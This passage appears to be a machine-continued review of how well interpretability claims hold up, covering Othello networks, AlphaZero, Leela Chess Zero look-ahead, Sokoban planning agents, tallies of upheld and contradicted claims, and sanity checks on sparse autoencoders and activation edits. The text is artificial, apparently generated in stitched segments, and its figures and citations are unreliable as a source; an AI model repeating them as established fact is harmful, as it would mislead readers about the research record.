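*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which shares no authors with the first paper, tested both original Othello networks using only their outputs. One test uses two different openings that lead to the same board. The legal continuations are identical, so a network that tracks the board should accept the same ones after both openings.

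In another test, the researchers let the network play out a game but sometimes replaced its chosen move with a random legal one. They counted how many games stayed legal to the end.

| Test | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Treats two routes to the same board alike | 0% | 98% |
| Legal games, no replaced moves | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
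| Legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

The 0% is partly due to a strict test. Vafa and colleagues counted a move as accepted if the network gave it a probability above 1%, and the network failed if there was a single mismatch in 30 sampled continuations. A network trained on championship games gives many legal but poor moves a probability near 1%, so small differences could make it fail. The network trained on random games spreads its probability fairly evenly over the legal moves, so most of them stay well above 1%.

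The results with replaced moves are harder to dismiss. If 1% of moves are replaced, only about 45% of 60-move games contain a replacement, yet the championship network made an illegal move in 34% of games. One unexpected but legal move was often enough to cause this. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had read about 90% of squares correctly from this network. The network had been trained on far fewer games, nearly all of which would have followed sensible play.

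In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether networks use the board when they learn something new. They trained their own networks on Othello, then gave each one a small extra task in which every board had a random label, 0 or 1. If a network's knowledge is organised around boards, it should give the same answer for two games that end in the same position. On this measure, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, almost the same as one with no Othello training (0.708). The networks also tended to give more similar answers for different boards if those boards had the same legal moves.

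This contradicts the claim that learning to predict Othello moves makes a network use the board as the natural basis for other tasks. The result is weaker evidence about what the network stores, because the activations also contain information about the order of moves, and a network that learns from a few examples may use that instead of the board. It is also unclear how well these networks had learned Othello. The paper gives the share of their top predictions that were legal as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another, while Li and colleagues' better network reached 99.99%.

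| Claim about Othello networks | Who tested it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A network trained on random games stores the board and uses it to predict moves | Li and colleagues, then Nanda and colleagues (one shared author), then Chawla and colleagues (independent, new networks) | Upheld |
| The stored board is essentially nonlinear | Nanda and colleagues | Contradicted |
| The network works out legal moves from the board | Nanda and colleagues | Narrowed, because it seems to use shortcuts late in the game |
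| A network trained on championship games also tracks the board | Vafa and colleagues, 2024 (independent) | Narrowed to familiar play |
| Many neurons in layer 5 follow short rules | Singh and colleagues (the team making the claim) | Upheld as a partial account |
| Networks trained on Othello use the board as a basis for new tasks | Vafa and colleagues, 2025 (own networks) | Contradicted |

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

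The first claims about chess concerned AlphaZero, a DeepMind network that learned to win by playing against itself, without seeing human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that probes of the network's activations could accurately predict many of the concepts that human players use.

Researchers repeated the probing of AlphaZero at different layers and stages of training. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), their probes could read the "bishop pair", the advantage of having both bishops, most clearly in the middle to late layers, and only very late in training. AlphaZero receives the board as input, so a probe might compute such a concept from the board alone. A clear improvement in the probe's results during training suggests that the network computes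 part of the concept.

This upholds the claim that AlphaZero's activations contain information about human concepts, at least for the concepts that became easier to read during training. It doesn't show whether AlphaZero uses that information to choose moves. A strong player's evaluation will correlate with many concepts that people have named, and a probe can detect those correlations. McGrath and colleagues also found that AlphaZero's opening play developed quickly around the time many concepts became readable, though the two changes may be unrelated.

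A later project, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched AlphaZero for concepts that people might not already have. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI system, and they had four top grandmasters study puzzles based on the concepts. This is a demanding test of whether a concept is useful and can be learned, but it is weaker evidence about how AlphaZero works. A concept could pass even if AlphaZero finds the same moves by combining several other patterns.

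### Looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Chess programs usually look ahead by searching through possible moves and replies, with a neural network suggesting which moves to try. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source program, also looks ahead without this search.

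Leela's network is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test squares one at a time. The version the researchers studied has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains that the original network also receives earlier positions from the game. Jenner and colleagues retrained it to use only the current position, so that they could alter that position without inventing earlier ones to go with it.

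Their main method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a network into another, as Mini and colleagues did with mazes. The researchers took a position where the best move depends on what happens later, and altered it slightly so that a different move was best. They then copied one square's activations from the altered position into the original. If the network became much less confident in the original best move, it was relying on information stored at that square.

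Jenner and colleagues found that squares involved in later moves had an unusually large effect on a chess network's choice of first move. For example, a knight check on one side of the board might win only because a rook can then give mate on the other side. A network that judged the check by its immediate effects would have little reason to depend on the square where the rook will land. Jenner and colleagues also found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input, that connected the squares of earlier and later moves.

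In a third experiment, they trained a probe to predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations. The probe was right 92% of the time in positions where Leela identified a single best line.

Together, these results support the claim that information about future moves affects Leela's choice in many complicated positions. They show less clearly how it gets that information. Strong players recognise many combinations at sight, and a network might likewise recognise a familiar arrangement of pieces and retrieve the whole sequence without calculating each move. The mating square would matter whether the network retrieved the sequence or calculated it. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a precise account of how the look-ahead works.

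They also acknowledge that they chose positions unusually likely to need look-ahead and studied only single lines of play, so they did not test whether the network compares alternatives, as a search would. Their results therefore did not establish the broader claim that Leela's network searches through possible games.

The 2025 follow-up that explains the retraining used the same retrained network, so its results can be compared directly with the first ones, but they can't show whether other chess networks look ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network, which would mean the network can contain information about a winning line and still choose another move. The claim about Leela should therefore be narrowed to say that look-ahead influences the network's choice in some positions but does not always determine it.

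According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Adam Karvonen showed in 2024 that a network trained only on written chess moves also represents the board accurately and uses it in its computations. He contributed to the work on Othello that found the network computes the board through an untidy set of small rules.

### From planning-like behaviour to a stored plan

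Planning in Sokoban is the clearest case of researchers turning a claim about behaviour into a testable mechanism. In the puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them. A box pushed into a corner that isn't a target is stuck, so a single move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a network called the DRC and trained it to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. It has no separate search program, but its layers have memory and run several times before each move, so it can keep computing while the screen stays the same. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence that led Guez and colleagues to conclude that the network plans. It learned from relatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes, and benefited from extra time to compute. When it received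 the first screen ten times before having to move, the share of puzzles it solved rose by 4.7%.

Extra time helps a planner, but it could also help a network that needs several steps to work out where the boxes and walls are. Improvement with extra time therefore supports the planning claim but does not show that the network has a plan. If the network does have one, its activations should encode moves it has not yet made, changing those activations should change its route, and extra time should improve the plan.

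Taufeeque and colleagues had tested all three predictions a year earlier, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their probes could read the network's plan from its activations, and editing the activations changed what the agent did. With each round of internal computation, the plan became more like the moves the agent eventually made. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports that the team's probes could read actions about 50 steps ahead.

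The edits matter because a probe could predict an agent's future moves without finding a plan. If an agent always takes the shortest route to the nearest box, a probe could predict many of its steps from the positions of the agent, the box and the walls. That explanation becomes much less likely if the agent changes course when researchers edit the supposed plan. These edits changed the planned actions themselves, whereas the edits to the maze network changed only the apparent location of the cheese.

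An edit can also push a network into an unnatural state and change its behaviour for the wrong reason, as researchers have documented in language models. The Sokoban evidence also comes from unedited runs, in which the same stored plan predicts what the agent does and improves with the extra computation that helps the agent solve more puzzles.

Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, provided more evidence by using a different kind of probe to look for information about how the agent and the boxes would later move on individual squares of the puzzle. Together, these predictions form a map of the planned route, which the researchers could follow as it developed. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, Bush and colleagues also found that this plan causally affected the agent's behaviour.

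Both teams were independent of Guez and colleagues, who made the original claim, but not entirely of each other, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both sets of papers. Together, the papers support the claim that this type of network forms a plan and acts on it.

Claims about how the plan forms have less support. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) splits the planning claim into eight parts. Four concern what probes can read, such as whether the network represents several future steps. The other four concern how the plan develops, including whether the network revises a bad route and whether it extends several partial plans at once. Another claim in this second group is that the plan grows forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until the two ends meet, as in bidirectional search.

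Bush and colleagues based their claim about bidirectional search on how the plans looked as they developed. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative, so the claim was still untested at that point. Bush and colleagues' reasoning resembles the older practice of inferring a strategy from a heat map, except that they were looking at a representation already shown to affect the agent.

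In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that do the planning. They found that many channels, which each hold one number per square, directly represent how inclined the agent is to move in a particular direction at that square. Some channels represent moves in the near future and others represent later moves. The "kernels" of the title are small sets of weights, applied across the whole puzzle, that extend a path from one square to the next. This account is much more specific than the claim that the network plans, so it is easier to prove wrong.

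The agent sometimes walks in circles before it pushes a box. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also interpreted this as a way to gain time before a move that it can't undo. They found that the stored plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. That fits their interpretation, but the agent could also be circling because its plan keeps changing, in which case the extra time would be a useful side effect.

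Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in DRC agents with more or fewer rounds of computation than the original network, in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban agent with a standard image-processing design instead of the DRC. All of these agents play on grids, where the network can lay out a route square by square. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

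## How many claims failed, and how far the count can be trusted

Nobody has tested most of the published claims about game-playing agents, so nobody knows what share of them is false. Of the tested claims, about half held up, a little over a quarter turned out wrong, and the rest held up in a weaker form. These shares depend on how one counts, and even more on who chose the claims.

### Counting rules and verdicts

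The table below follows five rules:

- A claim gets a row only if someone ran a test that could have gone against it. A result that fits a rival explanation equally well doesn't count, such as the finding that the Sokoban agent's plan changes faster while it walks in circles.
- The claim has to be about what a network does or contains, not about a map-making method.
- If parts of a claim have different verdicts, each part gets its own row.
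- A test is independent if at least one team that ran it shares no author with the team that made the claim. "Partly" means that the two teams share an author.
- Some testers wrote down a popular or natural explanation themselves in order to test it, although nobody had published it in that form. Those rows say "set up for the test".

The count includes the Othello networks, although they learned to predict moves rather than to earn reward. It also includes one agent from a driving simulator and one from a simulated room.

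| Claim | Level | Tester | Independent? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attention agent gets its information mainly from the bright regions | Location | Mott and colleagues | No | Upheld |
| A Ms. Pac-Man agent repeats memorised moves | Strategy | Annasamy and Sycara | No | Upheld |
| A Space Invaders agent shoots from the left whatever the formation | Strategy | Annasamy and Sycara | No | Upheld |
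| A Seaquest agent has not learned to surface for oxygen | Strategy | Rupprecht and colleagues | No | Upheld |
| A driving agent does not treat pedestrians as a danger | Strategy | Rupprecht and colleagues | No | Upheld |
| DQN and QR-DQN agents depend on the bricks in Breakout | Location | *Attention Trajectories* | No | Upheld |
| Agents in two-ball Pong favour the ball with more relevance | Location | *Attention Trajectories* | No | Upheld |
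| Two CoinRun features detect hazards and help the agent avoid them | Representation | Hilton and colleagues | No | Upheld |
| The CoinRun network detects buzzsaws through one feature | Mechanistic | Hilton and colleagues | No | Narrowed |
| CoinRun agents head right, not for the end wall | Strategy | Langosco and colleagues | No | Upheld |
| Eleven channels in a maze network carry only the cheese's position | Representation | Mini and colleagues | No | Narrowed |
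| A navigating agent uses stored activity as its destination | Mechanistic | Banino and colleagues | No | Upheld |
| The opponent's paddle affects the output of Pong agents | Location | Delfosse and colleagues | No | Upheld |
| Pong agents use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball | Strategy | Blüml and colleagues | No | Narrowed |
| Many neurons in an Othello network follow short rules | Mechanistic | Singh and colleagues | No | Upheld |
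| AlphaZero's activations contain human chess concepts | Representation | McGrath and colleagues | No | Upheld |
| Leela's network looks ahead | Mechanistic | Jenner and colleagues | No | Narrowed |
| Breakout agents aim at tunnels wherever they appear | Strategy | Tosch and colleagues | Yes | Contradicted |
| Training a network to track its position produces grid cells | Representation | Schaeffer and colleagues | Yes | Contradicted |
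| An Othello network trained on random games stores the board and uses it | Representation | Li, Nanda, Chawla and their colleagues | Yes | Upheld |
| That stored board is essentially nonlinear | Representation | Nanda and colleagues | Partly | Contradicted |
| The same network works out legal moves from the board | Mechanistic | Nanda and colleagues | Partly | Narrowed |
| An Othello network trained on championship games tracks the board | Representation | Vafa and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Narrowed |
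| A Sokoban network forms a plan and acts on it | Representation | Taufeeque, Bush and their colleagues | Yes | Upheld |
| A Breakout map lights up for tunnels in general | Representation | Atrey and colleagues | Set up for the test | Contradicted |
| The displayed score affects an Amidar agent | Location | Atrey and colleagues | Set up for the test | Upheld |
| Nearby enemies in Amidar are brighter on the map | Location | Atrey and colleagues | Set up for the test | Narrowed |
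| An Amidar agent avoids enemies by noticing them | Strategy | Tosch and colleagues | Set up for the test | Contradicted |
| A CoinRun agent heads for the coin | Strategy | Langosco and colleagues | Set up for the test | Contradicted |
| Pong agents follow the ball and look at the opponent only to aim | Strategy | Delfosse and colleagues | Set up for the test | Contradicted |
| Kangaroo agents try to reach the joey | Strategy | Blüml and colleagues | Set up for the test | Contradicted |
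| Othello networks use the board as the basis for new tasks | Representation | Vafa and colleagues, 2025 | Set up for the test | Contradicted |

Several papers supply two or three rows about the same agents, and these rows aren't independent pieces of evidence. If each testing paper counts only once, the 32 rows shrink to 21. A paper with mixed verdicts can then count by its worst verdict or by its best:

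| Way of counting | Upheld | Narrowed | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every row | 16 of 32 (50%) | 7 (22%) | 9 (28%) |
| One per paper, worst verdict | 9 of 21 (43%) | 4 (19%) | 8 (38%) |
| One per paper, best verdict | 13 of 21 (62%) | 5 (24%) | 3 (14%) |
| Without claims set up for the test | 15 of 24 (63%) | 6 (25%) | 3 (13%) |

The share of contradicted claims can range from 13% to 38% on the same evidence. Another reader would probably also add or drop a few rows.

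### Who chose the claim

The table looks very different once the rows are split by whose claim it was:

| Whose claim | Upheld | Narrowed | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testers' own | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Another team's, or partly so | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Set up for the test | 1 | 1 | 6 |

None of the 17 tests that teams in the table ran on their own claims contradicted the claim. Six of the nine contradicted claims were explanations that the testers had set up to test, such as the idea that a CoinRun agent heads for the coin. The other three were published claims: that Breakout agents aim at tunnels, that learning to track position produces grid cells, and that Othello-GPT stores the board in a nonlinear form. The claim that a Breakout map lights up for tunnels is also close to a published one, and counting it would make four.

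Location claims held up more often than strategy claims. Five of the six location claims held up, and the sixth held up in a weaker form. Of the 11 strategy claims, five held up, five were wrong and one was narrowed.

In all five strategy claims that held up, the agent is cruder than it looks, for instance because it repeats old moves or runs right whatever happens. The five that failed all credit the agent with a human purpose, such as rescuing the joey. This pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of flattering explanations, but testers set up four of the five failed claims, probably because they already doubted them. The Sokoban plan is also a clear exception, since it is a flattering claim that has survived tests by teams that had no part in making it.

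### The 46 surveyed claims

The claims that Atrey and colleagues collected are a better sample of what researchers were publishing, because nobody picked them for being testable. But only three of the 46 claims, from two of the 11 papers, had a follow-up experiment. All three held up. The other 43 could all be true or all be false, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 93% (43 of 46) based on the survey alone.

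One can try to narrow it by treating the few tested claims as a sample. Suppose that before seeing any results, every success rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely (a uniform prior). After *n* tests of which *s* succeed, the expected success rate is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses of their own and, on their reading, found support for none of them. This gives (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20%. With so few tests, the 95% interval is very wide. The table shows how the answer changes with the choice of sample:

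| Sample | Upheld | Expected success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrey and colleagues' own hypotheses | 0 of 3 | 20% | 1% to 60% |
| Surveyed claims tested by the teams that made them | 3 of 3 | 80% | 40% to 99% |
| Both together | 3 of 6 | 50% | 18% to 82% |

The first row probably overstates the failure rate, because the hypothesis about the Amidar score was partly right and partly untested. Without that hypothesis, 0 of 2 claims failed, which gives an expected failure rate of 25% and an interval of about 1% to 71%.

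The pooled figure of 50% is hard to defend because it combines two kinds of claim, while the formula assumes that all six tests are draws from one population with a single success rate. Research teams chose and tested three claims they had made about an agent's weaknesses. Critics of saliency maps chose and tested the other three, which are hypotheses about new agents. The pooled rate is 50% only because each group has three claims. If the critics had tested nine hypotheses and rejected them all, the formula would give 4/14, or 29%, even though researchers' published claims would be no less reliable.

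We can apply the same calculation to the seven claims in the large table that were tested by a wholly or partly different team from the one that made them. Three of the seven were wrong, so the expected failure rate is 4/9, or 44%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 76%. This is the most relevant estimate because it concerns published claims and outside checks. But it is based on only seven claims, four of them about Othello, and it depends on testers having chosen them more or less at random.

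### Why the tested claims aren't a fair sample

Atrey and colleagues picked behaviour that stood out, and Blüml and colleagues mostly picked altered games on which agents did badly. Choosing such cases instead of sampling at random is a sensible way to find errors, but it makes errors look more common than they are.

When authors test their own claims, the bias is in the other direction, toward counting too few failures, because a team that finds its idea is wrong can drop it before publication. Greydanus and colleagues, for example, gave up their first idea about the kill shot in Pong, and the survey doesn't list it among their claims.

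Journals and conferences may also favour papers that overturn a well-known claim over those that repeat an experiment and get the same answer. None of the papers in the table consists only of such a repeat. The independent support for Othello-GPT's stored board came from a project with a new question, about networks that learn two games at once. Outside tests that only supported a claim may therefore be missing from the record, which would make the 44% figure too high.

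Other claims are worded so that no test could refute them. For example, Yang and colleagues wrote that an agent playing the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly passed enough cars. They based this on its map shifting from the cars to the counter. A researcher could change the counter and see whether the agent drives differently, but no result would show whether it was celebrating.

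Another of their Enduro claims is much easier to test. They wrote that the agent recognises dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains and gets ready early for the next race. One could show the dawn colours at another time and see whether the agent starts to drive. Nobody in the survey ran that test, so both claims count as untested, but the first would have to be reworded before anyone could test it.

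### Why researchers tested so few

Before Toybox appeared in 2018, researchers had no Atari games they could easily edit. This is only part of the explanation. Atrey and colleagues point out that researchers could also run their Breakout brick experiments by painting the changes onto the picture, though this takes more work. For some claims, such as the one about nearby enemies in Amidar, recordings of ordinary play are enough for a first check.

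Incentives probably mattered more, although no study seems to have measured them. According to *Attention Trajectories*, most papers in this area propose either a new kind of map or a new agent with attention built in, and others use maps to showcase a new model. In such a paper the map is an illustration. Testing the paper's interpretation of the map takes extra work, and a bad result would make the new method look worse.

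The maps also looked right, so there seemed little left to check. Atrey and colleagues cite research suggesting that people learn video games by sorting objects into types and working out what causes what. Someone who knows Breakout and sees a tunnel highlighted on the map will readily come up with an explanation for it. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual practice as showing people a visualisation to demonstrate that it helps them understand the agent.

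### Practice since 2020

Some researchers who cite the 2019 survey changed their methods. *Attention Trajectories* quotes the survey's 7% figure and uses experiments to check what the maps suggest, including about the brick colours in Breakout and the choice between two balls in Pong.

A third experiment in that paper is less conclusive. The researchers trained agents to control a simulated human arm and press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. The agents relied more on information from the arm's joints than on vision, which suggested that they had memorised where the buttons were. When the researchers trained new agents with buttons that moved around, these agents attended significantly more to the buttons (p = 0.009). This fits the explanation, but moving the buttons for the original agents and checking whether they press the old positions would test it more directly.

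Nobody seems to have counted how many papers that cite the survey run interventions like these. Reviews of the field mostly count user studies. Saulières found that 55 of 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (23%) tested their method on users, and the same number compared their explanations with another method's. An earlier review of the same name, by Milani and colleagues (2022), found user studies in 12 of 49 papers (24%). A third review, cited in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), found them in 8 of 25. The reviews overlap, so they can't show a trend, but most papers in each had no user study.

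Explainable AI as a whole has a similar problem. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports that one paper in three relied only on anecdotal evidence and one in five tested explanations with users. *Fewer Than 1%* gives a lower figure for user testing, 0.7%. The figures probably differ because the first review covers about 300 papers from leading conferences, while the second covers a decade of literature from across the field.

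User studies wouldn't have caught the main errors in the table. The misleading Pong maps, for example, would probably have satisfied most users. Milani and colleagues say that researchers need to check whether explanations are accurate and useful, as well as whether people believe they are.

### Newer audits

The newest audits cover AI models other than game-playing agents, mainly language models, and none measures how many claims about their inner workings are false. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers and sorted the claims and the methods behind them into three levels. The lowest level is association, which includes claims that some activity inside the network tends to accompany a behaviour. The next is intervention, which covers claims that changing the activity changes the behaviour. The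 highest level covers claims about what would have happened in a particular case, or that a component is *the* mechanism for something.

Of the 185 claims the researchers could score, 99 (54%) used stronger language than the method supported. But a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned the labels, and when the researchers ran the same model again through an automated procedure, it flagged only 42%. When seven models judged whether claims went too far, they all agreed in fewer than half of the cases.

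The standard also places the words "represents" and "encodes" at its highest level, while editing a network's activations supports only claims at the middle level. "Othello-GPT represents the board" would therefore be too strong, although it is one of the best-supported claims in the large table. Joshi and colleagues say their figure isn't evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, and they describe one strongly worded paper whose results several groups have replicated.

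In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) asked a narrower question, whether papers stated and tested the assumptions that connect an experiment to its conclusion. One such assumption is that when one part of a network is switched off, no other part takes over its function. None of the ten papers they examined fully tested such assumptions, and three tested them partially. They chose the ten papers by hand, and one person coded them.

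Their larger sample of 30 papers adds little. They report that none has a section on these assumptions, but the two people coding the papers saw only details such as titles and abstracts, which usually don't reveal whether a paper has one. The audit also can't be compared directly with the survey of Atari claims, because a paper can run many experiments on its network and still fail the audit's test if it never examines the assumptions behind them.

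In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), researchers built an AI system that reruns the code behind a project. They tested it on 30 projects about the internals of AI models, and over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. However, AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, and most failures were problems with running the code, such as missing packages. A project failed a checklist item if it failed in any one of three runs. One rerun counted as a failure even though it scored 0.72, better than the original 0.66.

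Bai and colleagues also show why people rarely do such checks. Human experts needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, even with a checklist, and they missed 51 problems that the AI system found. The system missed 20 of the 87 problems that the experts found. Faster checking could make untested claims less common, but rerunning a paper's code tests only whether it produces the same numbers. The explanation drawn from an agent's heat map could be wrong even if the heat map is reproducible.

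### Replication rates in other sciences

Other sciences have larger and more systematic records. The SCORE project repeated studies of 274 effects from psychology, economics and other social sciences. About half held up, according to Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*. The success rate depends on which of the project's 13 definitions of success is used. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, concludes that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information to settle whether a finding held up. When that analysis combined each original with its repeat and corrected for likely bias in the original, 59% to 81% of the pairs still showed an effect, depending on the method.

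It is a coincidence that half of the claims in the large table held up too. The SCORE teams tested whether an effect appears again when someone repeats the study. A psychological effect could replicate every time even if the theory behind it were false. Most tests of game-playing agents check whether an explanation correctly predicts what happens in a new situation, a test that is usually harder to pass.

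An easier standard is whether a second team can get the published numbers from the same data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. Teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the authors' final data, but only 28% from the raw data. Much of the trouble came from steps before the analysis, such as deciding which data to exclude. Someone repeating a heat-map study has to make similar decisions about which agent, moments of play and map to use.

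The closest equivalent to a SCORE replication would be to retrain the same kind of agent from a new random start, make the same map, and see whether the same pattern appears. Banino and colleagues did something similar when they retrained their position-tracking network. Nobody seems to have done this for the best-known heat maps, such as those used as evidence for the kill shot in Pong and the "tunneling mode" in Breakout.

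## Whether the record applies to claims about the inner workings of current models

Most current claims about the inner workings of AI models concern language models. For example, researchers claim that a particular pattern of activity represents a particular idea, or that a model selects the last word of a line before it generates the middle. They disagree about whether such claims have the same weaknesses as earlier interpretations of heat maps.

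*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that tools for explaining AI models also produce false findings, much as a standard brain-scan analysis did in a 2009 experiment. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The analysis checked a huge number of spots in its brain without allowing for chance, and found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Many of the AI tools, including some that intervene on the network, produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

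The opposing view is that heat maps are the wrong comparison, because researchers now edit a network's internals and predict what will change. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, published circuit tracing, a method that graphs how features inside a model influence one another and the next word. In a companion paper, the team applied it to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line about grabbing a carrot, the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". When the team suppressed the activity that seemed to represent "rabbit" before the second line began, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed too.

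Hanna and Ameisen argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that claims about planning need this kind of evidence, because a probe can predict what comes next without finding a plan, as in Sokoban. In a joint post by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the work to biology, because nobody designed the mechanisms inside these models.

### Readable features in random networks

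Much of this work uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here *x* is the model's activations at some point, each *d* is a fixed direction called a feature, and each *z* is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any one time. As in CoinRun, researchers name a feature by looking at the examples where it is strongest, though here a language model often writes the description. They score the description by how well a language model can use it to tell where the feature is active.

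Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model random noise instead of words, and the scores were close to chance. For the smallest models, the trained version scored higher than the random one.

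A random network can score well because it responds differently to different words. If a feature is active only on the word "bank", the description "the word 'bank'" is correct even though the network has learned nothing about banks. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few words or word pieces. In trained networks, features in later layers were less specific to single words. The trained features may therefore be more meaningful, but the usual score doesn't reflect this. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, where sparse autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones, so this problem may be worse in language than in board games.

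Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover known features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and set the autoencoders to look for the same total number of features and the same number active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations.

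Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to those values. This time they used activations from real language models:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
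| Making precise edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random versions had learned more than the name suggests. In one of them, training could move each direction until its similarity to its random starting point fell to 0.8. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to the direction training moves it towards, whereas two random directions in the smaller of the two models would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The results therefore show that the tests, one of which edits the model, barely distinguish a fully trained autoencoder from a much more restricted one, but not that random features are as good as learned ones.

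In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether autoencoder features were useful for detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks that the detector had not seen in training. A simple linear probe on the model's activations detected them almost perfectly. Detectors that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

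The team made autoencoder research a lower priority but kept the tool for exploring data. They had used it to find, for instance, that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a detector could have used to tell them apart. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could do similar jobs about as well. Neither result shows that the features are false, because a feature can be real and still make a poor detector. But if the features were the concepts a model uses, they would probably beat simple methods more often.

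### Edits that work for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an edit to a network can have exactly the predicted effect and still mislead, even though editing is supposed to give stronger evidence than naming the network's features.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 when a sentence is about a woman and −1 when it is about a man, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary sentence, although raising it would make the model write "she". A researcher suspects that gender is stored along the diagonal between the two units. To test this, the researcher runs the model on a sentence about a man and replaces only the value along the diagonal with the value from a sentence about a woman. The activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model writes "she".

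The model never uses the diagonal to store gender, even though the test seems to confirm that it does. The edit turns a difference in a unit that has no effect on later computation into activity in a unit that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where a language model identifies which of two people receives something. The misleading direction was in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere that does carry the information and confirmed its role with further experiments.

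Researchers had used causal tracing to find where language models store facts, such as which city a landmark is in. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that how well an edit to a layer changed a fact was "essentially unrelated" to whether causal tracing located the fact there. This may be because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, an edit can create a new route to the desired answer in a layer where the fact was never stored. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

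For a while it was unclear how often this happens. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push activations outside their normal range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) then created a test with known answers. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test sentence, so the models behaved as before. After each of 1,405,500 interventions, they could switch the pathways off and see whether the result depended on them.

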